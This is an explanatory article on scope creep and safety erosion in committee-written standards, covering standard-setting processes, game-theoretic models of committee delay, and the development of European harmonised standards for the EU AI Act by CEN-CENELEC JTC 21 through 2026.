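# Scope creep and safety erosion in committee-written AI standards and evaluation frameworks

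## How standards committees work and why they add requirements

A technical standard is a document that specifies how to make, describe or test something, so that products from different firms work together or reach the same level of quality or safety. Committees write most standards, and in artificial intelligence (AI) they also write much of the detail on how to comply with the law. A statute may require a system to be accurate and robust but leave a standards body, a drafting group or a benchmark working group to decide what a developer has to do, record and measure.

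Committees can add new topics, duties and permitted variants to a draft before it is published, and again with each later edition. Many of these additions are sensible individually, but the worry is that together they leave the original safety goal worse off than it was at the start. Committee-written rules for AI are too new to have a record of outcomes that could test this, but internet security, product evaluation, banking and car safety have such a record going back decades.

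### Who writes standards

Most industrial standards are voluntary, and private bodies rather than governments write them. Yates and Murphy trace this method to the engineering societies of the late 19th century. In the 20th century it became the basis of national and international organisations, including the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Members of technical committees do the work by seeking agreement on a proposed text.

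The members of ISO and its sister body for electrical and electronic technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are national bodies. In Europe, the committee CEN covers general standards and CENELEC covers electrotechnical ones, and the two act together so often that people write them as one name. EU law recognises them and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the organisations that develop standards in support of legislation. According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and experts apply to join through a national standards body.

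The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, is looser, and anyone may post a draft. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) describes how the IETF, which dates from 1986, grew from a circle of academic and government researchers into a forum with large commercial stakes. People from private-sector organisations made up about half of its participants in 1993 and over 80 percent by 2001.

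Industry consortia are often the quickest. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) contrasts formal organisations, which are often slow and open to anyone, with special interest groups, which are often small and invitation-only and can agree quickly. Observers tend to find the slower bodies' approval more convincing. Government institutes also write similar documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for instance, can consult widely and then publish guidance on its own authority, without a members' vote.

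### From proposal to publication

At the IETF, participants who have identified a problem ask to form a working group. A steering board of roughly twenty people has to approve the group, partly to stop sponsors from looking for a friendlier group. Members then post Internet Drafts and argue over them on a mailing list and at three meetings a year. When the chair judges that the group has reached "rough consensus", the group holds a last call for comments from its members. The board then reviews the draft and issues another last call to the whole IETF. If no serious problem emerges, the draft becomes a numbered Request for Comments.

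The European path is more formal. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the recognised bodies write at the Commission's request, to give detail to an EU law. The request names the legal provisions that need support and sets target dates. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the process for AI. Working groups of JTC 21 draft the text. An annex maps its requirements to the legal provisions they serve, and Commission-appointed consultants check the mapping. The draft then goes to enquiry, when the public can comment and the national bodies vote. Once the committee has dealt with the comments, the national bodies hold the final ballot, called the formal vote.

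The verb in each sentence of a standard determines how binding that sentence is. In a European standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. The IETF has a similar list of capitalised keywords. Changing one word can therefore make a required feature or configuration optional, and anyone who judges a standard by its length will miss the change.

Most standards bodies decide by consensus, which requires more than a bare majority but less than unanimity. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) quotes the ISO and IEC rulebook, which defines consensus as general agreement in which no significant group with a stake in the outcome keeps opposing it on a point of substance. The IETF has no formal definition, but its participants usually take rough consensus to mean the dominant view of a group, supported by well over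 51 percent of active members. The chair decides whether it exists. Under these rules, a minority that keeps objecting cannot always stop a text, but it can slow it down, which gives the rest of the committee a standing reason to change the draft to end the objections.

### How a voluntary text gains legal force

A standard is not binding in itself, but a harmonised standard acquires legal effect when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then apply a presumption of conformity, which means they assume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to any authority that doubts the product, which must now show that it does not conform. A firm can still comply in another way, but it must then justify its own method in detail.

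In her doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, which draws on interviews with JTC 21 experts, Gornet (2025) concludes that this legal weight often makes harmonised standards mandatory in practice. She also finds that many of the value judgements in European AI regulation are made late in the process, in the standards rather than in the law.

The Commission does not draft harmonised standards, but it keeps some control over them by writing the request, sending observers to committee meetings, and reviewing the finished text before deciding whether to cite it. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, find that for AI it has been more active than usual in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. The reasons they review for delegating to standards bodies are that these bodies have expertise that lawmakers lack, can update a standard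 more easily than a legislature can amend a law, and can settle sensitive questions away from public view.

The presumption makes each clause more important. If a committee drops a test or softens the "shall" that requires it, a firm can skip the test and still benefit from the presumption. The legal duty behind the test remains, but it is harder for a regulator to enforce.

### What counts as scope creep and as safety erosion

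Scope creep occurs when a standard or evaluation expands to cover, require or permit things beyond its stated purpose. The core safety goal is to prevent the harms, including security breaches, that the document's commissioners wanted it to address. Safety erosion is a change that makes the document serve that goal less well than an earlier draft, version or mandate did.

Testing whether creep caused erosion requires a statement of the core goal that predates the change, a comparison of dated versions from before and after the change, and evidence of the change's effect on the goal. The statement can come from a law, a standardisation request or the scope clause of a first edition. It must predate the change because almost any text can look like a failure when judged against a goal that a critic supplies afterwards. The best evidence of an effect is a count of breaches, bank failures, injuries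 or deaths. Where nobody has counted, it may still be possible to show that a product could pass the later version and cause a harm that the earlier one would have caught. This evidence is weaker because it shows that protection has shrunk on paper, but not whether anyone has been harmed.

Scope creep and safety erosion can occur separately. A committee can erode safety by deleting a requirement, and added scope can make systems safer. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard that ignored data governance would fail to ensure trustworthy behaviour, and that a single evaluation at launch is not enough for a model that its provider keeps updating. They also argue that the standard should require monitoring after sale and tamper-proof logs of safety-relevant functions. These requirements would lengthen a draft that lacked them, but that alone would not make them harmful scope creep.

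### Four routes from added scope to weaker protection

The most obvious way new requirements can erode safety is dilution. Committees, laboratories and compliance staff have limited time, and a new item takes some of it from the old ones. New items can also reduce the weight of old ones in a score. If a rating is the plain average of four items, the core safety item counts for a quarter of it. With eight items it counts for an eighth, so a product can more easily make up for a bad safety result with good results elsewhere. A floor prevents this by setting a minimum result on one item that good results on other items cannot offset. Dilution may be the cause if the core item's weight or testing time shrank and products then did worse on it.

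Weak options survive when a committee cannot agree to drop an old or favoured feature and permits it instead. Farrell and Simcoe note that many standards include "vendor specific options" to allow for product differentiation. Such options may cause some incompatibility in ordinary products, but they can do much more harm in security, because an attacker needs only one weak configuration that a real system still accepts. Options also interact, which is a serious difficulty in IPsec, an internet security standard with many optional features. An attack through a feature that the standard allowed but did not need would be evidence of this harm.

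A standard can gain duties to plan, document and review while losing limits on outcomes. Bisconti and Galisai explain why general AI standards tend to do this. A miss rate that people would accept in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so a standard that covers both cannot set a single threshold. It can require each provider to run a risk process and leave the thresholds to sector standards. This division of labour is reasonable if the sector standards get written, but without them a provider could satisfy every clause and still sell a system whose error rate nobody has limited. Gornet is more critical, arguing that standards bodies stay at a high level to avoid hard choices and so end up recycling the ethics charters they were supposed to make precise. However, a standard without limits has eroded only if an earlier version or its mandate included them, though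 it may be a poor standard either way.

Adding requirements can reduce safety even when the text is sound, because it can delay the standard or send the proposal to another venue. Each added topic gives members one more thing to disagree about, and the standard protects nobody until it is finished. A sponsor who expects a strict answer may also take the proposal to a more lenient standards body. To show that safety suffered, one would want a dated period without the standard, and harm during that period that the standard as first planned would have prevented.

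### Why committees add

Committees often add a requirement because someone has found a real gap. The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas to support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, and each area involves many tasks. Bisconti and Galisai's sketch of a workable standard includes hazard analysis, data records, test plans, access controls and incident response, and each of these seems worthwhile. But real gaps don't explain why a committee would keep adding requirements after the additions stopped helping.

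One explanation is that committee members trade favours. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed formally that when legislators trade votes, a trade benefits those who make it but may harm those outside it. If everybody trades, everybody can end up worse off.

In a hypothetical committee, three factions make decisions by majority vote. Each faction wants to add one clause, which would give it a benefit of 2.5 but impose a burden of 1 on every faction, including itself.

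| Extra clauses in the text | Faction A | Faction B | Faction C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's | +1.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| A's and B's | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| A's, B's and C's | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Each clause would fail by two votes to one on its own, so A and B agree to support each other's. Both clauses pass, A and B each gain 0.5, and C loses 2. C then has a strong reason to find one more vote for its own clause, perhaps by promising support on another document. If it succeeds, all three factions end up at −0.5, worse off than if no clauses had been added.

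Everyone here could be acting in good faith, and each clause could be a genuine safety measure, but the result depends on the figures. A clause that benefits its sponsor by 2.5 and burdens the factions by 3 in total leaves the group worse off, however it gets in. If each clause were worth 4 to its sponsor, the same trades would leave every faction 1 better off. Riker and Brams also had in mind a real failure, described in E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study of American tariff writing, in which a plan to favour a few worthy industries ended up protecting so many as "to destroy the logic and sense of the policy".

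The paradox may not carry over to standards bodies, which decide by consensus. In a follow-up with the same main title, *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Uslaner and Davis (1975) extended the analysis to a unanimity rule and found a paradox there too. Farrell and Simcoe raise a different difficulty, which is that a member who has received a favour may not return it. That objection seems weaker within a single document, where both favours can go into the same ballot. But Riker and Brams were writing about legislatures, and although their argument gives a reason why a standard might grow, it doesn't show that trades made any particular standard grow.

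Consensus may also make additions hard to reverse. Deleting a clause takes much the same agreement as adding it, and the clause's sponsor is usually there to object.

In Simcoe's model, each committee member sponsors a rival proposal. In every round, members spend resources to take part and may improve their designs. The member with the best design then makes an offer, which can include concessions, and the others accept or refuse. The model simplifies consensus to unanimity. It predicts that the committee will stop at the right moment, when further improvement is no longer worth the wait, if members gain nothing privately from seeing their own technology win, or if the receiver of a concession gains as much as the giver loses. When members do have private gains and concessions benefit the receiver less than they hurt the giver, members hold out too long.

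Committee members rarely pay each other to agree, partly because doing so could cause antitrust trouble for their firms. Instead, they compromise on licensing terms and on the technical text. Simcoe remarks that longer argument does not necessarily produce a much better standard if concessions are wasteful because the committee is trying to satisfy conflicting demands within the design. An extra option or clause looks like this kind of concession, but Simcoe did not count options or clauses, so the link to scope creep is an inference.

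He measured the time from a draft's first submission to its last. His main sample holds 2,601 Internet Drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003 and that were revised at least once. Those that became proposed standards took 774 days on average. He gauged commercial stakes with a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on a group's mailing list that ended in dot-com or dot-net. A group with many commercial members might be slow for unrelated reasons, such as a harder technical problem, so he compared standards with informational and experimental documents. These go through the same publication process, often in the same groups, but carry no endorsement and give members little to fight over.

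Compared with those documents, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of roughly eight months. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when Simcoe used only differences within each working group. It rose to 12.3 days, with a wide margin of error, when he accounted for contested standards that had ended up on the other track. The effect was largest in the layers of internet technology where innovation was fastest and firms had proprietary products to defend, conditions that also exist in AI.

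This is good evidence that conflict over who gains slows a committee down, but it doesn't address safety. Simcoe warns that the results have no straightforward implications for welfare, because he could not put a value on technical quality or on what users gain or lose by waiting. In earlier drafts, he also found that standards that took longer to develop attracted more citations, which may mean that they were better or only that they were more important.

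Farrell and Simcoe (2012) rule out compromise and model consensus as a war of attrition. Two sponsors each know the quality of their own proposal but not of the other's, and the contest ends when one concedes. The winner then receives *W* times the quality of the winning proposal, and the loser receives *L* times that quality. They measure vested interest as *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*. A sponsor with a better proposal gains more by holding out, so the weaker side concedes first and the better proposal wins, but the delay reduces its value. If the losing proposal has quality *q*, the fraction of value that remains is (*K*(*q*)/*μ*)^*v*, where *μ* is average quality and *K*(*q*) is the part of that average that comes from proposals at least as good as *q*.

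If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and winning is worth twice as much as losing (so *v* is 1), the surviving fraction is 1 − *q*². Three quarters of the value survives when the losing proposal has a quality of 0.5, but only 19 percent survives when it has a quality of 0.9. The contest therefore wastes the largest share of value when both proposals are good, even though the choice between them matters least then.

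Farrell and Simcoe show that an immediate coin toss can do better than this, and so can a neutral participant who breaks the deadlock, even one who knows nothing about the quality of either proposal. Rules that reduce vested interest, such as rules on patent licensing, shorten the wait and still let the better proposal win. These results are theoretical, and the paper tests none of them on data. In the model, delay sorts good proposals from bad, which is evidence against the assumption that slow committees choose badly. But the model leaves out an option that matters for scope creep, which is that a real committee facing a long wait can easily avoid it by including both proposals as options.

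Sponsors of a technology can also seek out a friendlier standards body. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) treats a standards body as a certifier whose endorsement persuades users to adopt a technology. A body less sympathetic to sponsors is more likely to refuse endorsement, but its approval convinces more users. The model predicts that sponsors of attractive technologies will choose friendly bodies and make few concessions, while sponsors of weaker ones will need a tougher body's approval and have to concede more. Chiao and colleagues tested this on a database of nearly 60 organisations and found, as predicted, that bodies more oriented towards sponsors demanded fewer concessions.

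The concessions measured were patent-licensing terms, and it is uncertain whether safety requirements follow the same pattern. If they do, the products that appeal most to users would face the least scrutiny. In Europe, the presumption of conformity limits forum shopping because only the recognised organisations can write harmonised standards. Some forum shopping is still possible, since those organisations can adopt an ISO text in full.

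### Rival explanations

A standard can also become less protective for reasons unrelated to its growth. Critics of AI standards are likely to point first to industry capture, in which firms shape the rules that will bind them, and large firms have a clear opportunity to do so. Farrell and Simcoe cite an estimate that a medium to large corporate user spends $50,000 a year on each standards body it joins, and report that Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 in 2003. Gornet found that large multinationals were over-represented in the European standards organisations. Their experts tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society members struggle to find the time and money to take part.

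Capture and scope creep differ in who pushes for a change and who benefits. A captured committee weakens a text in ways that suit an identifiable group of firms, and it may delete requirements as readily as add them. In scope creep, members from many sides, including public-interest members, add requirements, and the combined result may suit nobody. Drafts, comments and attendance lists can sometimes show which has happened, but a firm that wants a rule to fail can make capture look like scope creep by adding extra requirements.

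Political deregulation starts outside the committee, when a government narrows the mandate or postpones the duty and the committee revises the standard to match. Hennessy and Mügge list rescinding authority and reducing material support among the ways public authorities can steer standards bodies, so a weaker standard may reflect a political choice that the committee only carried out. The order of events helps distinguish political causes from the committee's own habits. If the political decision came first and the text tracks it, those habits explain little. If slow drafting came first and politicians then gave it as a reason to relax the law, both contributed, and it would be hard to say how much each did.

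The remaining possibility is that a committee writes a vague duty because nobody yet knows how to measure the thing in question. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same AI model can give different outputs for the same input, that small shifts in the data can cause large drops in performance, and that benchmarks often reward surface pattern matching. A test can support a legal limit only if independent laboratories can run it and get similar results. Where they cannot, a duty to follow a process may be the most a committee can honestly write. This defence is less convincing if an earlier draft contained a limit that laboratories could measure, or if the committee left out a test that laboratories were already running.

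## The European standards for the AI Act, 2023 to 2026

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI for critical infrastructure, education, employment and the courts. The provider, the firm that puts such a system on the market, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards to detail these requirements, and their committee JTC 21 took on the work.

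By late 2026 the Commission had cited one of the standards it asked for, and the EU had postponed the duties those standards were supposed to explain. The committee's list of projects had grown well beyond the Commission's request.

### A missed deadline and a postponed law

The Commission first requested the standards more than a year before the EU published the final act. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation for member states by JTC 21's secretariat, gives the original deadline as April 2025, which the committee missed. In the second quarter of 2025, the Commission replaced the request and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start. Even punctual delivery would have left almost no time for the Commission to assess the standards or for firms to apply them. By September 2025, the secretariat did not expect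 the first standards until the second half of 2026.

The secretariat blamed the delay on the technical difficulty of first-of-their-kind standards, the time needed to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who had never drafted a standard before. In December, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), coordinated by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reported that Commission officials blamed the delay largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations could be right, since a committee can have plenty of members and still lack people who can write a testable requirement.

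The drafts themselves also had problems. In early 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all of them. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the reviewers' main concerns were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together. These concerns suggest that JTC 21 had not settled what each document should cover, though they don't show that the documents covered too much.

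An argument over whether to use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management had already taken more than a year. In *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, an expert on the committee said that large American technology companies had pushed to use the standard. It covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the campaign group that it fitted poorly with a law about products. The standard also treats risk as risk to the organisation, and the expert feared that firms could then weigh people's rights against profit. The Commission reached a similar view and ruled the standard unsuitable for the act's quality management duty. The delay probably made people safer, because the quicker choice would have addressed risks to organisations instead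 of the harm that the act is about.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to reduce administrative burdens on business. Its AI part tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support tools. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the resulting law took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the duties would have begun, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

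The Commission gave the missing standards as its reason for postponing the law, and they were a real obstacle. When the Omnibus took effect, CEN and CENELEC had adopted one main standard, two weeks earlier, and the Commission had not yet cited it. But the duties could still have started on time, with each provider justifying its own methods. Article 41 of the act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" to fill such a gap. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, although it might issue guidance.

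The decision to postpone was therefore political, and the Commission wanted to reduce the burden on business anyway. Lobbying may have encouraged the delay, but the evidence here doesn't show how much. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, notes that slow progress on the standards had prompted suggestions to delay parts of the act. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of slowing JTC 21 deliberately, but they thought the aim was to keep the work in international bodies rather than to postpone the law. The order of events suggests that late drafting gave politicians a reason to delay the law and that they chose to use it.

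Whatever its causes, the postponement is the clearest loss of protection in this case. It gives providers 16 months without the duties for some high-risk systems and 24 months for others. That period began only in August 2026, so it is too early to usefully count any harm the duties would have prevented.

### How far the work programme grew

In September 2025 the secretariat listed five foundational standards that JTC 21 was writing in response to the request, and gave three other subjects as examples of supporting standards. Most of this work was unfinished nearly a year later.

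| Requested subject | JTC 21 project | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, sent to enquiry in May |
| Trustworthiness framework | prEN 18229, in several parts | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
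| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |

The committee's full programme was much larger. According to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026 and had another 35 in development. Its projects included competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, a method for measuring the environmental impact of AI, guidance on training organisations in AI ethics, and guidance on managing risk in critical digital infrastructure. None of these is among the subjects that the secretariat linked to the request.

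The total of 53 documents overstates how much the committee had to draft. Using a progress chart that Hallensleben published in autumn 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards then in development closely resembled international ones. Other documents are technical reports, which contain no requirements for firms. The count can also rise without new content. The trustworthiness framework had two parts in late 2025 and three by July 2026, one each for logging, transparency and human oversight. The programme was already large before the committee missed its first deadline, since the 2024 chart showed several dozen items.

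JTC 21 was also entitled to take on this extra work, because its terms of reference cover European "market and societal needs" as well as support for EU law. A standard for AI ethicists goes beyond the Commission's request but adds nothing to the requested standards themselves. If projects like this weakened protection, they did so by taking up experts' time.

There is some evidence that the ethicist standard and the trustworthiness framework competed for attention. ETUC's February 2026 newsletter shows one working group handling the standard and both parts of the framework in the same few weeks. The group met on 7 and 9 January to settle objections to the part on logging, transparency and oversight, and on 28 and 30 January for the part on accuracy and robustness. Its members also had until 10 February to challenge the editor's answers to comments on the ethicist standard, for discussion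 on 12 February. By July the ethicist standard had been published and the trustworthiness framework was still in draft. However, different members may have worked on each project, and agreeing on what an ethicist should know is probably easier than agreeing on a test for robustness. The overlap shows that the group divided its attention, but it is weak evidence that this delayed the framework.

The boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's technical work responded to the competition on 30 September 2025 by postponing registration of any new proposal without a direct link to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's November 2025 newsletter. They accepted that some of the proposals met market needs. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through enquiry, and even then the responsible working group must finish dealing with the comments before it can start anything new.

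The pause applies only to new projects. In December 2025 the same working group still had projects on sustainability, ethics training, ethics tools, fundamental-rights impact assessment and critical infrastructure, and all five remained on Luxembourg's list the following July. The boards' decision therefore could not free up the time the committee had already committed to other work. A stronger rule would have suspended those projects too, though this would have set back the people who wanted them.

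JTC 21 also removed material from the requested risk management standard to finish the draft sooner. It set aside contributions towards a catalogue of AI risks and planned to take them up as a separate project in 2026. The draft still has an informative annex with examples of hazards, which offers guidance but imposes no requirements. Providers may get less help in spotting dangers they had not thought of, but they should get the main standard earlier.

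### The October 2025 acceleration

Two weeks after the pause, the technical boards agreed to speed up the requested standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out the plan. A small drafting group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for information and final comments. The drafts would then go to enquiry as usual. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish them without a formal vote. The committee would save any comments for the next version and begin work on it straight after publication. The boards wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026.

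Skipping the formal vote also skips the revision that comes before it. The national bodies could approve a draft while pointing out a serious flaw, and CEN and CENELEC could publish it without fixing the flaw. If the Commission then cited the standard, firms could rely on the flawed clause until a new version replaced it. CEN and CENELEC promised to start that version immediately but gave no date for finishing it. The plan would also limit scope creep, because nobody could use the comment stage to add another clause.

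CMS reported that several committee members expected the measures to undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, and that critics thought a smaller drafting group would weaken the principle on which standards bodies work. The affected drafts, on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, are also the ones members found hardest to agree on. A small group can settle such disagreements faster, but partly because it excludes some of the people who disagree.

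CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that it had consulted the publicly funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. It pointed out that every draft would still go to the working groups and to an open enquiry. JTC 21's chair also worked with the project leaders on an implementation plan that took account of the experts' concerns. These assurances address the complaint about secrecy better than the one about the missing vote, because an open enquiry is of limited use if the committee cannot act on the comments before publication.

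The plan had not produced quick results by the following summer. In February 2026 the working group on datasets and bias aimed to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June, ahead of enquiry. In July both drafts and the trustworthiness framework were still in development.

### The quality management standard

EN 18286 sets out how providers should run a quality management system, the set of procedures a firm uses to keep its work in line with the law. It was the first requested standard to reach enquiry. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, but the national bodies rejected it in January 2026. It fell short on both the number of members in favour and the population-weighted count. The national bodies and others had submitted 1,288 comments.

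A draft can have unanimous support in a working group and still fail the enquiry vote. Experts in a working group speak for themselves and their employers, while national bodies vote at enquiry according to positions they form after discussion with their own members. Experts who have spent years on a text may also be readier to accept it than people reading it for the first time. In this case the enquiry was a real check on the drafters, whose agreement did not predict agreement outside the group.

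Because the first vote had failed, the standard could not use the October shortcut to skip the formal vote and be published with its comments unanswered. The project editor drafted answers, and the group spent five days in London in March discussing requests to reconsider them. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the revised standard on 12 July 2026, about 15 months after the original deadline. The Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act and notes that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management.

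The revision could have strengthened or weakened the standard. The title, subject and link to Article 17 stayed the same, but the effect on safety depends on individual clauses, such as whether a "shall" became a "should". CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the bodies that take part, so the public cannot see whether the people who submitted the 1,288 comments wanted stricter duties, looser ones or clearer wording. The Commission had to judge whether the final text met Article 17 before citing the standard, so the citation is some evidence against serious erosion. But a standard can meet the law and still protect people less well than the draft before it.

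JTC 21 has also put ISO/IEC 42001 forward for adoption as a European standard, alongside EN 18286, but ISO/IEC 42001 will not be a harmonised standard. Two European standards will then cover similar aspects of AI management but have different legal effects, which may confuse buyers who know only that a firm follows a European standard.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The risk management standard, prEN 18228, comes closest of all the requested standards to the act's core safety goal. Work on it began in April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the project page of DIN, the German standards body. The draft was due to go to enquiry in February 2025 but did not go until 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, which reproduces the draft's opening pages.

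The 71-page draft sets out a sequence of steps. A provider starts with the system's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse, then identifies hazards and the situations in which they could hurt someone. For each risk, it estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. It tests the system, adds controls in a fixed order of preference, and checks whether the remaining risks are acceptable, first one by one and then together. After the system goes on sale, the provider has to keep collecting information and act on it.

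Everything in this sequence depends on the criteria. The scope clause requires providers to set objective criteria but adds that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose two firms sell software that screens job applications. One allows its error rates for men and women to differ by at most 2 percentage points, and the other allows 15. Both could carry out every step. The second firm would have to give evidence for its choice and take account of the state of the art, but the scope clause sets no figure that would rule out 15 points.

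The omission doesn't count as safety erosion, because there is no sign that the committee removed a limit. Article 9 of the act only requires the risk remaining after mitigation to be acceptable. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticises the article for not defining "acceptable". Under the earlier scope of prEN 18228, which ETUC's newsletter summarised in February 2026, the standard was to provide a way to determine whether a provider's measures achieved "an acceptable level of risk", but the scope didn't specify that level either. The new draft keeps a version of that check in its clauses on residual risk.

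The scope narrowed between the two versions. The earlier text covered effects on individuals, organisations, markets and society, and mentioned the needs of vulnerable people. The new scope covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes risks faced by organisations. That exclusion addresses the problem that had made ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. The scope clause no longer mentions vulnerable people, though the draft still defines vulnerable groups and includes everyone under 18 among them. Overall, the committee seems to have brought the document closer to its purpose, which is the opposite of scope creep.

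The draft takes many of its definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide to writing about safety in standards. It adds interference with fundamental rights to the guide's definition of harm and removes damage to property and the environment, which now counts only if it could go on to affect someone's health or rights. The addition follows from the AI Act and greatly expands what a product-safety method has to handle. The removal makes the draft's definition of harm narrower than its definition of a serious incident, which is copied from the act and includes serious harm to property or the environment.

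The draft also borrows its idea of acceptable risk, which causes a deeper difficulty. It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", but leaves the company to turn those values into criteria. It describes consulting affected people as useful for this, and its annex on criteria for fundamental rights is only informative.

Critics can fairly say that this sets no minimum requirement for the core safety goal. For most high-risk systems, the act lets the provider assess its own compliance. A firm could therefore choose the criteria, test against them and declare that it had passed. If the Commission cites the standard, the firm would also benefit from the presumption of conformity. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could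 complete every required step on bias and still cause harm. Hallensleben agreed that standards that focus on process tend to make an outcome harder to enforce.

The Commission's own criteria for standards strengthen this criticism. It told the Ombudsman that it would use a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC to assess whether the AI standards offer "a guaranteed level of protection". Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the firm's competence or resources. A draft that lets each provider choose its criteria and includes clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence is hard to reconcile with this list. But Article 9 requires a risk management system, and a standard for such a system has to specify what the firm must do. Part of the conflict therefore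 comes from the act itself, which uses the methods of product safety to impose duties on organisations.

The main counterargument is that no single figure can suit every use, a point Bisconti and Galisai make about general standards. Fundamental rights strengthen this argument. The draft distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. Whether interference with a qualified right is lawful depends on the case, so no percentage can settle it. There is also a democratic argument that a private committee with many industry members may be the wrong body to decide how much discrimination or injury society should accept.

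These arguments against a single numerical limit are convincing, but a standard can set limits in other ways. It could rule out any criterion that accepts interference with an absolute right, or require a new system to do at least as well as the method it replaces. It could also make providers publish their criteria, so that regulators and buyers could compare them. Sector standards could then add numerical limits. Until they do, the protection prEN 18228 gives will depend heavily on how closely regulators question the criteria providers choose, and a presumption of conformity would make those criteria harder to challenge.

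DIN issued the draft in English in June 2026 and in German and English in October. The scope section of both versions includes the same sentence about acceptable levels. iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. If the standard is published then, providers will have about eight months with it before the first high-risk duties begin.

### Accuracy and robustness

In late 2025 the committee approved a new scope for prEN 18229-2, the part of the trustworthiness framework on accuracy and robustness. Like the scope for risk management, it covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for systems in any sector. It includes no minimum result, although accuracy should be easier to specify because a laboratory can often measure it.

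Related projects specify how to evaluate computer vision systems and, at the international level, systems that process language. They should help laboratories get comparable results for the same system, but measurement methods don't specify how good those results have to be. The defence that no single figure fits every use is also weaker here than it is for risk in general, because a committee could set a minimum for a specific task, such as recognising pedestrians in camera images.

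By July 2026, Luxembourg's list of the parts of prEN 18229 no longer included accuracy and robustness. Part 2 was now about transparency, and part 3 covered human oversight. The list includes only major projects, so JTC 21 may still be working on accuracy and robustness under another number. If the committee finished the other parts first, providers would have standards for recording and explaining what a system does before they had one for how well it should work.

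### Who takes part

If large companies control JTC 21, capture could explain its vague requirements better than scope creep does. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to be members. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13, or 9 percent, from civil society. The Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every membership.

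In spring 2025, 146 of 195 eligible participants answered the committee's own survey. Citing the results, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. It had earlier acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that most participants still came from industry. Different categories may explain some of the gap, because a self-employed consultant could count as an independent expert in the survey and as a consultant in the campaigners' count. Neither sample is necessarily representative, and the Commission holds no official figures.

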